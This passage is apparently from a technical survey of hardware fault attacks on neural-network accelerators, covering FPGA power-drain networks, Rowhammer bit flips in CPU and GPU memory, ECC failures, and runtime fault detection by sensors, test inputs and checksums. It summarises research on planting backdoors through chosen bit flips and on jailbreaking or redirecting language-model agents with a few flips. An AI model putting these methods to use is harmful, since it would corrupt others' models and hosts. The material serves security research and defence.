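At a 5.8% success rate, an attacker needs about 17 attempts on average. In the test with a 13% success rate, 76% of the first successes came within ten attempts, almost exactly what independent attempts would give. The team used different boards for the two methods, so the near-perfect results for voltage glitches don't prove that they work better in general. The team also added signals to the program to mark the start of the target operation. Without those signals, finding the right moment would be harder.

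Hommes and colleagues tested four backdoor detectors, which did worse the deeper the trigger lay in the network. On the digit classifier, all four detected a trigger in the input image, three detected a trigger in the first convolutional layer, and one detected a trigger in the second. On the colour-photograph classifier, the counts were three, one and zero. Most of these detectors assume that the trigger is a pattern in the input, but a trigger inside the network leaves no pattern in the input.

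One of the programs, STRIP, detected the backdoor almost perfectly when the testers injected the fault during the test, but it then rejected nearly all the clean images too. A defender would also have to know which fault to inject.

### A neural network that disturbs its neighbour

On a shared FPGA, the source of the faults can itself be a neural network. Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026), in *PWNN*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, built a network that draws so much power on certain inputs that neighbouring circuits make timing errors. A digital circuit uses most of this power when its bits switch between 0 and 1:

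P ≈ V² × f × C

V is the supply voltage, f is how often the bits switch, and C is the electrical capacitance that they charge and discharge. A sudden rise in switching causes a sudden rise in current, which lowers the voltage that everyone on the chip shares:

V_drop = I × R + L × (dI/dt)

I is the steady current, R is the resistance of the supply wiring, L is its inductance, and dI/dt is how fast the current changes. The lower voltage slows the neighbour's logic, so t_logic in the timing condition may exceed the time available.

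The attacking network is binarized, meaning its weights and activations can only be +1 or −1. It uses a moderate amount of power on random inputs. But the attacker has also prepared two inputs that affect nearly every part of the circuit differently, so alternating between them makes a very large number of bits switch at once.

The team first measured the effect on a 256-bit adder. As in the example of 127 + 1, a carry had to travel along a row of ones, and a larger voltage drop stopped it earlier. They then attacked an AES encryption circuit on two AMD development boards, with 500,000 encryptions per board. On the smaller board, a single attacking network caused errors in 19.5% of encryptions. On the larger board, the average error rate rose from 2.8% with one to 99.5% with eight.

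To recover the secret key, the attacker needed errors confined to a single byte. These were most common with five networks, occurring in an average of 11.8% of encryptions, and fell to 1.1% with eight. As with the large probe on the Neural Compute Stick, more disturbance caused more errors but gave the attacker less control over them. Distance gave the victim some protection against one to three attacking networks but made little difference against five, so a provider can't rely on spacing customers apart.

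The victim in these experiments was a cipher, and nobody has shown that the same network can make a neighbouring classifier fail. It is plausible, because in *DeepStrike* a purpose-built circuit made a classifier fail through the shared power supply. But neural networks tolerate errors that ciphers don't, so the cipher's 99.5% error rate doesn't imply a similar rate of wrong classifications.

The Karlsruhe design is harder to ban than older circuits that waste power. Cloud providers can reject designs with suspicious structures, such as logic loops that switch as fast as possible. This network contains none, because AMD's open-source tools generated it, and it passed the standard design checks. The harmful behaviour depends on weights and inputs that the customer can change after the provider approves the circuit.

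Xu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the voltage during operation. But they point out that the provider can't tell from a drop measured on the board which customer caused it. The provider could stop the attack by resetting the whole FPGA, but this would also interrupt every other customer's work.

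## How do bit flips in memory damage a model, and does error correction stop them?

A flipped bit in a stored weight, unlike a clock glitch, keeps doing harm until someone reloads the model. Rowhammer lets an attacker cause such flips just by running a program on the same machine as the victim. Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs isolated flips, and until August 2026 it had stopped every published Rowhammer attack on a GPU.

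### How activating one row changes another

Computers and GPUs keep most of their data in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells regularly by reading it and writing it back at full strength. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical refresh interval of 64 milliseconds for DDR4, a common type of desktop memory.

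Reading a row of memory requires activating it, and each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows, making their cells leak charge faster. Rowhammer activates a row so many times between two refreshes that a neighbouring cell loses too much charge to be read correctly. In an invented example, a cell normally keeps 80% of its charge until the next refresh and reads as 1 if at least half remains. If hammering makes it leak four times as fast, only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% remains, and the cell reads as 0. The refresh then writes this wrong value back at full strength.

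The attacker never writes to the victim's data, so ordinary access permissions don't prevent the flip. Memory manufacturers have added a defence called target row refresh, in which the chip checks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have bypassed this defence on several generations of memory.

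Most memory cells don't flip no matter how hard an attacker hammers. Small manufacturing differences determine which cells flip and in which direction. Roy and colleagues tested three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules, each from a different manufacturer, and found at least one cell that could be flipped in 7.1% of the pages (blocks of 4,096 bytes) on one module, 36.7% on another and 60.9% on the third. With sustained hammering, the same cells flipped every time, so an attacker who has mapped a module can predict its flips.

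### A few chosen flips and many random ones

Rakin, He and Fan introduced the bit-flip attack on weights in 2019. The attacker uses knowledge of the network to find the few stored bits that would do the most harm if reversed, and flips only those. The MIT survey is referring to an attack of this kind when it reports that 10 to 20 flips can reduce a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

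Random flips usually do much less damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested them on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, by flipping each bit in the tested layers with a probability of 0.03%. Those layers have about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. The paper reports perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 100 means the model does about as well as someone choosing at random among 100 equally likely words.

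Most of the 500 trials left perplexity close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. Looking for the cause, the researchers found individual bits that could reproduce the collapse on their own, the kind a bit-flip attack searches for.

A bit flip can change a floating-point weight far more than an 8-bit integer weight. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 65,536, giving about 655. An 8-bit integer format stores a whole number and multiplies it by a scale factor that many weights share. If the scale factor is 0.001, the same weight is stored as 10. Flipping the top bit changes the stored number to −118, which represents −0.118. The error in the floating-point weight is about 5,000 times larger, so attacks on integer models generally need more flips.

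### A backdoor fitted to one memory module

On a real memory module, the bit the attacker wants to flip may be in a cell that resists hammering, and hammering may also flip other bits nearby. To measure how much this matters, Roy and colleagues ran an earlier attack, OneFlip, on their three modules. OneFlip plants a backdoor in a floating-point model by changing one bit.

The backdoor attack worked well on the memory module with the fewest weak cells. On the module with the most, its success rate fell to 66.7% for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 64.2%. The attack did worse there because unwanted flips damaged the whole model. An owner would be much more likely to notice this damage than a working backdoor.

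Roy and colleagues propose ROBBIN, an attack that builds a backdoor from the bit flips that the memory module produces, including those an earlier attacker would have considered side effects. The attacker must know the model's weights, have an ordinary user account on the victim's machine and have already mapped the weak cells in its memory. The trigger is a patch covering about a tenth of the image.

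The team attacked two image classifiers on a desktop computer, testing an 8-bit integer and a 32-bit floating-point version of each. The test images came from CIFAR-10. On all three modules, the models assigned about 90% of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%, compared with 90 to 94% before the attack. The integer models needed between 70 and 434 bit flips.

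These success rates overstate the effect of the flips, because the patch alone, with no change to the weights, already made the model give the wrong answer for about half or more of the images. The table gives the results for ResNet-20 on one of the modules.

| Number format | Success with the patch alone | Success with patch and flips | Normal accuracy before | Normal accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
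| 8-bit integer | 62% | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| 32-bit floating point | 49% | 90% | 91% | 85% |

The flips added 33 and 41 percentage points. That is still a large effect, but an attacker who could put a patch in front of the camera would have a fair chance of success even without Rowhammer.

Roy and colleagues also tested the attack on a larger classifier, ResNet-50, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, and normal accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. They don't report how well the patch worked alone in this test, so how much the flips contributed is unknown.

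A loss of four to six points in accuracy might alert an owner who tests the running model. But the flips exist only in working memory, so reloading the model from the unaltered copy on disk before examining it erases the evidence.

In the proposed defence, the operating system uses the same map of weak cells to keep weights out of pages that contain them, so the attacker has nothing to flip. On the module in the table, this restored normal accuracy to 91% and reduced the attack's success to that of the patch alone. The defence loses between 7.1% of memory pages on the best module and 60.9% on the worst. Avoiding only the weakest pages would lose less memory, but Roy and colleagues leave that to future work, along with tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

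### Language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a handful of bit flips can damage a language model, even though language models have far more weights than image classifiers.

*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps. In one version of the attack, a trigger in the user's prompt activates the harmful behaviour. This version succeeded 92.6 to 99.2% of the time, depending on the model, while accuracy on ordinary inputs was 90 to 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success levelled off at around 40 flips, which change at most about one in 200 million of the model's roughly 8 billion weights. Methods designed for image classifiers did much worse, even with 100 flips.

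An attacker may not need access to the exact model they target. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, contain a public language model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) identified harmful bits in public language models and then, without a new search, flipped the bits at the same positions in vision-language models built on them. Accuracy fell by at least half in every configuration tested. A company that adds image processing to a public language model therefore can't assume that keeping the combined model private hides its weak points.

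Besides causing wrong answers, attackers may use bit flips to jailbreak a language model, which means making it comply with requests it would normally refuse. *PrisonBreak*, a 2025 paper by Coalson and colleagues, reports doing this with at most 25 flips.

An attacker still has to cause these flips in physical memory. *TFL* (2026), another attack on language models, used Rowhammer for this step on a test machine. It found about 5.5 million flippable bits, split almost equally between flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, and limited the attack to 50 bits. An attacker therefore has many bits to choose from, as long as nothing corrects the flips before the model uses the data.

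### GPUHammer and the case for ECC

Most large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory chips. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to cause Rowhammer flips in GPU memory. Their attack, GPUHammer, ran as an ordinary user's program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory. Flipping one bit in the exponent of a single weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes.

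GPUs had seemed a difficult target because they refresh their memory more often than ordinary computers do and take longer to access it, so an attacker can hammer it fewer times between refreshes. Saileshwar explains in the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* that the memory chips are soldered to the board, so the team couldn't easily observe what its programs did to them. The researchers could tell they were making progress only when a bit flipped, and they nearly gave up before they saw that happen.

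*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrates bit flips only in GDDR memory. According to the paper, NVIDIA uses GDDR in both consumer and server GPUs but reserves high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for servers. The attacker must also share the GPU with the victim.

Turning on ECC stopped GPUHammer but slowed machine-learning tasks by up to 10%. In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA recommended enabling ECC on workstation and data-centre products from several generations, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports. The Toronto team warned at the time that an attack with more flips might overwhelm ECC.

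### How the code corrects one flip and misreads three

These cards use a type of code called SECDED, short for single-error correction, double-error detection. The memory stores a few check bits with each chunk of data. Each check bit makes the number of ones in a group of bits even, so a flip causes a mismatch in every group that contains the flipped bit. The designer arranges the groups so that the pattern of mismatches gives the position of a single wrong bit. A final check bit covers the whole chunk and shows whether the number of flips is odd or even.

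A small code of this kind protects four data bits with three position checks and one overall check. The first seven bits are numbered 1 to 7, or 001 to 111 in binary. When several bits flip, the position checks combine the flipped bits' positions digit by digit, giving 1 where the number of ones is odd and 0 where it is even.

| Flipped positions | Result of the position checks | Number of flips | Response |
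|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101, or position 5 | Odd | The memory flips bit 5 back, and the data is correct |
| 3 and 5 | 110, or position 6 | Even | The memory reports an error it can't correct |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 001, or position 1 | Odd | The memory flips bit 1, and four bits are now wrong |

In the last row, three flips produce the same checks as a single flip at position 1. The memory therefore changes a bit that was correct and records a successful repair, which engineers call silent data corruption.

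NVIDIA does not publish the details of its error-correcting code. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from experiments that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data, a memory overhead of 6.25%.

The desktop processor in the ROBBIN experiments doesn't support ECC, which would probably have repaired most of the flips. The integer models received between 4 and 20 flips per page on average, and a page contains 256 chunks of 16 bytes, so most flips would have been the only one in their chunk.

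### GPUThor

GPUThor is a much more intensive attack from the same Toronto group. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks (separate sections of memory) on each of four NVIDIA workstation GPUs for 24 hours per bank. They then counted how often two or three flips fell in the same 16-byte chunk.

| GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Chunks with two flips | Chunks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
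| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. Even on the A5000, only about one bit in 23,000 flipped, so the great majority of weights were still out of reach. But the increase was enough to undermine ECC, because double flips become more common much faster than single ones. If flips land independently of one another, the expected number of chunks with two flips is approximately

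n² / 2m

where n is the number of flips in a bank and m is the number of chunks. The A6000 had an average of 14,311 flips in a bank of about 8.4 million chunks. The formula gives 12 double flips per bank, close to the 13 that the team found. GPUHammer caused about two flips per bank, for which the formula gives one double flip in roughly four million banks. A 7,000-fold increase in flips makes double flips about 50 million times more common.

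The team could test ECC only on the A6000 in its own laboratory, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that left ECC off and gave customers no way to turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack takes over the host with ECC on for all four cards, but the team's paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

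With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks. Each bank averaged 23.5 uncorrectable errors in a day of hammering, or about one an hour. Early coverage in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported a lower count of 11 uncorrectable errors, plus one silent corruption, from one bank over a day.

An uncorrectable error on one of these cards stops every program using the GPU, which is then unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could make a cloud machine unavailable 22.7% of the time, assuming each recovery takes 0.3 hours. After the ninth such error in one bank, the card reports a fault that qualifies it for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

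The team also corrupted the tables that the GPU uses to find data in memory, which let an ordinary user's program gain root access, meaning full control of the host computer.

### Did GPUThor change a model's answers?

Lin and colleagues measured how many flips the attack caused, how quickly it could take over a computer and whether it could defeat ECC. They did not test how the attack changed a model's answers. The Toronto group's evidence of harm to a model's accuracy still comes from GPUHammer, which used a card with ECC off.

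It applies fairly directly to other cards with ECC off, such as the three the team rented. GPUThor produces thousands of times more flips than GPUHammer on the same A6000, so an attacker would have many more weights to choose from.

With ECC on, a flip can change an answer only if it escapes correction without causing a crash. Four days of hammering in the A6000 test produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, which is too few to give a reliable rate for silent errors. An attacker who wanted to corrupt a weight unnoticed would probably crash the card many times first, and the silent error would then have to fall in a weight that mattered. It might just as well land in unused memory or in one of the many bits that hardly affect the output, though The Next Web describes such an error as "a wrong weight nobody will find".

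Root access is more worrying because it often lets an attacker overwrite weights directly. Lin and colleagues did not demonstrate this on a model, but it requires no new discovery about neural networks. ECC still protects the weights from most individual flips, but it no longer guarantees that the card stays available or that the owner keeps control of the host.

### What NVIDIA now recommends

NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, a few days before the researchers published GPUThor. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, NVIDIA advises owners to keep ECC on but not treat it as a complete defence. It also advises them to turn on the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and to review how customers share GPUs. For systems that need more assurance, NVIDIA recommends its data-centre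 products. A driver update doesn't fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

NVIDIA holds that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host, and the experiments support "limit" better than "block". Lin and colleagues took over the host with the IOMMU on by using the silent corruption, which is rare. The more common route, through uncorrectable errors, required the IOMMU to be off, as it often is by default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The IOMMU is designed to protect the host, so it doesn't protect weights in the GPU's own memory.

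The notice also advises owners to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. This should work reasonably well against GPUThor. On the A6000 with ECC off, there were about a thousand flips for every chunk that had two, so a protected card should record a surge of corrected errors well before silent corruption becomes likely. Lin and colleagues caution that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. A monitor therefore has to respond to the first sharp rise, because a steady count later could mean the counter has stopped working.

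The researchers give stricter advice, which is not to share cards between customers who don't trust each other. They also recommend restricting untrusted programs on single-user cards.

Replacing the card may help, although the evidence is limited. Lin and colleagues found no flips on several other NVIDIA GPUs, including the L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30, a server card with HBM. They tested one gigabyte of memory on each and say these cards may have a different version of target row refresh that a more sophisticated attack could evade. Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, which makes it harder for an attacker to crash other customers' work. These GPUs still use SECDED, so an attacker who managed to cause three flips in one chunk could corrupt data silently.

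A stronger error-correcting code could correct more flips but would use more memory and bandwidth. Another option is to count each row's activations and refresh its neighbours before their cells lose too much charge, which would prevent the flips. Either change has to be built into the hardware, and researchers have not yet measured how much activation counting would slow a GPU.

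## How can an accelerator detect a fault while it is running?

Many of the attacks described so far make an accelerator give wrong answers while it otherwise runs as usual. Detecting them requires health monitoring, which means checking during operation whether the hardware still computes correctly. A chip can use sensors to measure the disturbance that causes a fault, run test inputs with known answers, or check the arithmetic behind each real answer. All of these methods miss some faults and can raise false alarms.

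### Sensors for heat, light and glitches

A sensor can raise an alarm before a wrong answer leaves the chip, and it works the same way for any network. But it detects only the kind of disturbance it measures, and only nearby. A single temperature sensor can miss a local hot spot, as Nishida and colleagues argue for photonic chips. In the earlier example, warming one phase shifter by 42 °C reversed an MZI's outputs. If only 1% of that rise reached the sensor, its reading would go up by 0.4 °C, which is easy to mistake for a change in workload. A very low alarm threshold wouldn't help much, because ordinary workloads would set off the alarm too.

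Electronic chips can also carry sensors for faster disturbances. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists several designs for security chips. One detects laser pulses by measuring stray current in the body of the silicon. It added 28% to the area of an encryption circuit but only 0.3% to its energy use. Another detects clock glitches and takes up a fixed 0.0048 square millimetres. Neither would detect Rowhammer, for which the closest equivalent is the error counter that comes with ECC.

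A sensor can't show whether a disturbance changed an answer. In the experiments on the Neural Compute Stick 2, 48% of electromagnetic pulses had no measurable effect on accuracy, but a good pulse sensor would have reported those too. These alerts help an owner who wants to know when the device is under attack, but they are false alarms for an owner who only wants correct answers.

### A cipher that doubles as a sensor

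Maji and colleagues, from MIT and Northeastern University, built what they describe as the first neural network accelerator chip with built-in detection of fault attacks. The chip recognises thumbprints for a smart card and reads its weights from external memory. A small encryption circuit, which uses a lightweight cipher called Craft, helps it detect both wrong data arriving from memory and wrong arithmetic inside the chip.

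To protect the data, the designers set the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight so that the weight contains an even number of ones. For example, 00000100 becomes 00000101. No weight changes by more than 1, and the effect on accuracy was negligible. The chip can then detect any odd number of flips in a weight. Two flips in the same weight would keep the number of ones even and go undetected, so the designers also encrypt the weights.

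The weights are encrypted in blocks of 64, with the top bits of all 64 grouped together, then the next bits, and so on. If a fault changes even one encrypted bit, decryption scrambles a bit position across the whole block. Each weight then has about a 50% chance of still containing an even number of ones, which it needs to pass the check. The chance that all 64 pass is 0.5⁶⁴, or less than one in ten quintillion. The chip checks incoming thumbprint data in the same way.

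The cipher acts as a sensor for faults in the arithmetic. It runs alongside the multipliers, and a small circuit tracks whether each group of four bits in the cipher's internal state should have an odd or even number of ones. Ciphers are very sensitive to faults, so an electromagnetic pulse broad enough to disturb the multipliers will probably disturb the cipher too.

The team made 100,000 attempts to introduce errors into each of the model, the input data and the arithmetic, and the chip detected every error. The true miss rate for each of these kinds of fault is therefore probably below 3 in 100,000. The protection added 5.9% to the chip's area. It also raised the energy for each multiply-accumulate step by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules, which is a lot for a battery-powered device. Duplicating the calculation would take much more space. One encryption chip in the team's comparison that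 did this needed 104% more area.

The perfect detection rate for arithmetic faults depends on a broad pulse. The team used a probe 4 millimetres in diameter. A laser focused on one multiplier might not disturb the cipher. The paper does not report a false-alarm rate.

### Test inputs with known answers

A monitor can also check for faults by running an input whose correct output is on record. Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues proposed such an intrusion detection system in their 2023 paper on attacks against photonic accelerators. At start-up, the system sets the optical components to a few known configurations, sends light through them and records the outputs. Later it repeats these steps and raises an alarm if an output has changed by more than a set threshold. The paper doesn't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

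The same researchers developed the idea further in *SerIOS* (Göhring de Magalhães, Nicolescu and Nikdast, 2023), where they call the stored outputs "golden values". In a simulated multiplier with 12 MZIs and four outputs, heat from a neighbouring circuit lowered the power at one output by 1.73 decibels, or about a third. The other three changed by at most 0.71 decibels. The team also simulated several other optical networks and switches, triggering attacks at random moments and running each scenario 100 times, and SerIOS detected every attack.

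The monitoring circuit made up about 16% of a complete system with processing cores, but about 52% of a system that had only an optical controller. The circuit also grows quickly with the size of the accelerator, and a design with 36 Mach-Zehnder interferometers (MZIs) needed about five times as much monitoring logic as one with 12.

Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues put the time for one check of the 12-MZI circuit at 228 nanoseconds, but the delays they list add up to only 72 nanoseconds under their formula. Both figures assume that the MZIs settle in 6 nanoseconds. Heaters take 1 to 10 microseconds to settle, so the four test configurations would take at least 4 microseconds on a heater-tuned chip, and the chip would then have to restore its weights. Thousands of inputs could pass through in that time.

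SerIOS runs its checks at intervals, so a brief fault may begin and end between two of them. If a 228-nanosecond check ran once every millisecond, a fault that lasted 10 microseconds and began at a random moment would overlap with a check only about 1% of the time. In *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint*, Ahmed and Tahoori (2024) raise this objection to separate tests in general, and add that designers have to generate and store many test inputs. A trojan already active at start-up would also affect the golden values, so later tests would match them. Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature changes can cause false alarms, and suggest using a microring as a thermometer to correct for this.

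Testing before every image would shorten the gaps between tests. Nishida and colleagues calculated the overhead for their simulated digit classifier. Checking every entry of an N-by-N optical matrix takes at least N test vectors, and each vector needs one pass through the multiplier.

| Optical matrix | Passes to classify one image | Test passes | Added latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 945 | 16 | 1.7% |
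| 64 by 64 | 65 | 64 | 98% |

A larger matrix processes the image in far fewer passes but needs more test vectors, so testing takes up a much larger share of the time. Using whole test images would be worse, because the accelerator would have to classify at least ten of them, one for each digit, along with each real image.

However, the 98% figure depends on the network being very small. If a larger network needed 10,000 passes through the same 64-by-64 matrix, 64 test passes would add only 0.64%. The calculation is therefore a weak argument against test vectors for the large networks that most need an accelerator, though it is a good one for small networks on large multipliers.

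Test inputs work better for faults that build up slowly, such as drift in resistive memory. *Monitoring the Health of Emerging Neural Network Accelerators with Cost-effective Concurrent Test* describes a small set of test patterns for ReRAM accelerators that are hard for the network to classify. In the earlier example, "cat" scored 300 and "dog" 250, so the "cat" score could fall by 10% without changing the answer. On a borderline test image with scores of 300 and 295, a 2% fall in the higher score would change the answer. A few such images can therefore reveal drift before it changes the answers on ordinary images.

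Data centres run similar tests on a much larger scale. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) describes a tool called Fleetscanner that tests every machine once every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. If a fault appeared at a random moment, the next test would come three to four weeks later, on average. Another tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers all the machines within days.

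Both tools look for silent data corruption, which can arise in arithmetic as well as in memory. Meta finds it in about one device per thousand, often because of a manufacturing defect. Some defects cause errors only with particular data, voltages or temperatures, so a device can pass the tests and still fail on real work. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for suspicious patterns in software errors instead of running tests. According to Meta, it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

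### Checksums on matrix multiplication

A checksum checks the real computation as it happens, so it can detect a fault that lasts for only one image. The usual method for matrix multiplication, which dates from a 1984 paper by Huang and Abraham, calculates the same total in two ways.

Suppose an accelerator multiplies the inputs 1 and 2 by a weight matrix with the rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The outputs are 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 and 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16, which add up to 29. Adding up each row of weights first gives 7 and 11, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 is also 29. If a fault turns the 16 into 48, the outputs add up to 61 and the totals no longer match.

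*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes how another checksum can locate the error by multiplying each output by its position and adding the results. Here that total should be 1 × 13 + 2 × 16 = 45, but the fault makes it 109. The excess of 64 is twice the excess of 32 in the plain total, so the error is in output 2.

This check can't detect a weight that was already wrong in memory when the accelerator added up the rows, because both totals contain the same error and still match. To detect such weights, the owner has to calculate the row sums from a clean copy of the model and store them safely.

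The extra arithmetic is small for large matrices, less than 0.1% for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, but the slowdown in practice is greater. Gao and colleagues report an average slowdown of 11.98% on Ascend accelerators, a line of AI chips.

With whole numbers, the two totals match exactly unless a fault occurs. With floating-point numbers, they can differ even without a fault because the two calculations round differently. The owner must therefore choose a threshold that is high enough to allow for rounding but low enough to detect faults. The traditional formula for this threshold fails for bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in AI.

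In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) set the threshold by measurement instead. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications on an NVIDIA T4 GPU, fitted a distribution to the rounding differences and chose a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped single bits in the finished results.

| Bit flipped | Detected out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 166 |
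| Lower half of the exponent | 138 |
| Sign | 156 |
| Upper four bits of the fraction | 10 |
| Lowest three bits of the fraction | 0 |

The misses in the last row matter little, since those flips typically change a value by no more than about 3%. Exponent flips are more of a concern. The checksum detected 76% of them, short of the 90% target Khosla set before collecting data. The false alarm rate is also a concern. At one false alarm per million multiplications, a network that performs 100 such multiplications per image would raise a false alarm about once every 10,000 images.

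Khosla also found a bug that other detectors could easily share. Some exponent flips make the checksum a non-finite value. In floating-point arithmetic, "not a number" never counts as greater than a threshold, so a simple comparison misses some of the most extreme errors. This bug lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some of his tests.

Gao and colleagues calculate a separate threshold for each row from the values in the matrices. In their tests, this method raised no false alarms and detected every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 numbers. They also found that the check is about a thousand times more sensitive if it is done before the chip rounds the results to 16 bits, though this requires changing the multiplication software.

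Faulty machines in real use were a harder test. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, added checksums to a language model that they trained on 15 machines known to be faulty. The checksums frequently flagged errors on only one of them. They needed 32-bit numbers because in bfloat16 they raised false alarms on healthy machines.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors may have been too small to distinguish from rounding error or may have arisen outside the multiplications. Running the checksums also left the chips less busy with their normal work, which may have made faults rarer. These machines had natural defects, and an attacker who causes large errors would be easier to detect. Still, the result suggests that detection rates for artificial bit flips may not hold for real faults.

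Another approach is to look for unusual activations. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) monitor as few as two hidden layers, because harmful faults usually produce extreme values or shift many values at once. A limit on extreme values would probably have detected the 12 collapses on the Neural Compute Stick 2 in which the scores reached the chip's maximum. It would be less useful for the ten in which the scores stayed in their normal range, unless the hidden layers contained extreme values.

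### Balanced output partitions

Ozen and Orailoglu (2020) build a check into the network. They divide a layer's outputs into two halves and train the network so that the halves have nearly equal sums. The correct class can still have the highest score because the network learns to balance that score with the scores of other classes. During operation, the accelerator subtracts one sum from the other and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

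In this invented example with four outputs, the threshold is 1 in either direction.

| Situation | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | First half minus second half | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 − 7 = 0 | Class 1 |
| Output 3 rises by 5 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 − 12 = −5 | Class 3 |
| Outputs 2 and 3 both rise by 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 − 12 = 0 | Class 3 |

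Both faults change the answer, but the check detects only the one that affects output 3 alone, because the two halves stay equal when outputs 2 and 3 rise together.

The check needs only a few additions per image and no stored test inputs. It covers the computation only up to the class scores, so it would have missed the argmax attack by Malik and colleagues.

### SecONN's check at several wavelengths

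Ozen and Orailoglu designed their method for digital hardware, and Nishida and colleagues adapted it to photonic accelerators in SecONN. A digital coprocessor compares the two halves, so the optical circuit needs no extra components for the basic check. Training the network for balance didn't reduce its accuracy, which was 97.8% with the check and 97.7% without it.

SecONN repeats the check with light of other wavelengths to detect faults that leave the two halves equal. The accelerator computes its output with light at 1,550 nanometres and uses light at 1,500 and 1,600 nanometres only for checking. A phase shifter affects each wavelength slightly differently, so a setting that shifts the 1,550-nanometre beam by half a cycle shifts the 1,500-nanometre beam by about 3% more and the 1,600-nanometre beam by about 3% less.

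A fault that balances at one wavelength is therefore less likely to balance at all three. The fault in the last row of the table, for example, might raise output 2 by 4 and output 3 by 6 at another wavelength, and the difference of −2 would trigger the alarm. All three beams pass through the chip at the same time, so the additional checks don't delay the answer.

Simulations on 10,000 test images introduced phase errors of a quarter, a half and three quarters of a cycle into each phase shifter in turn. SecONN detected an average of 88.7% of the wrong answers that the simulated attacks caused, compared with 86.6% when it used one wavelength. In the worst case it detected 60.3%, compared with 59.7% with one wavelength.

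The extra wavelengths catch about 21 more wrong answers in every thousand, while 113 still go undetected. Most of the benefit comes from the balanced training. The small gain probably isn't worth two more light sources, especially since the simulation assumed that manufacturing variation was negligible and that only the phase shifters responded differently to each wavelength.

Nishida, Orailoglu and colleagues presented *PrometheusFree*, the later version of the work for laser attacks, at a conference in January 2026. In a Japanese-language poster on simulating how well optical neural networks resist physical attacks, Nishida and Shiomi (2026) report that a checksum detected about 96% of laser attacks during operation. This isn't necessarily an improvement on SecONN's 88.7%, because the attacks are different and the 96% refers to attacks detected, whereas SecONN's figure refers to wrong answers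 detected.

### How false alarms hide rare attacks

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Nishida and colleagues most likely set SecONN's threshold so that the detector flags 5% of clean images. They call the 5% a "misdetection (false negative) rate" without attacks, but a false negative is a missed attack, so it can't occur without one.

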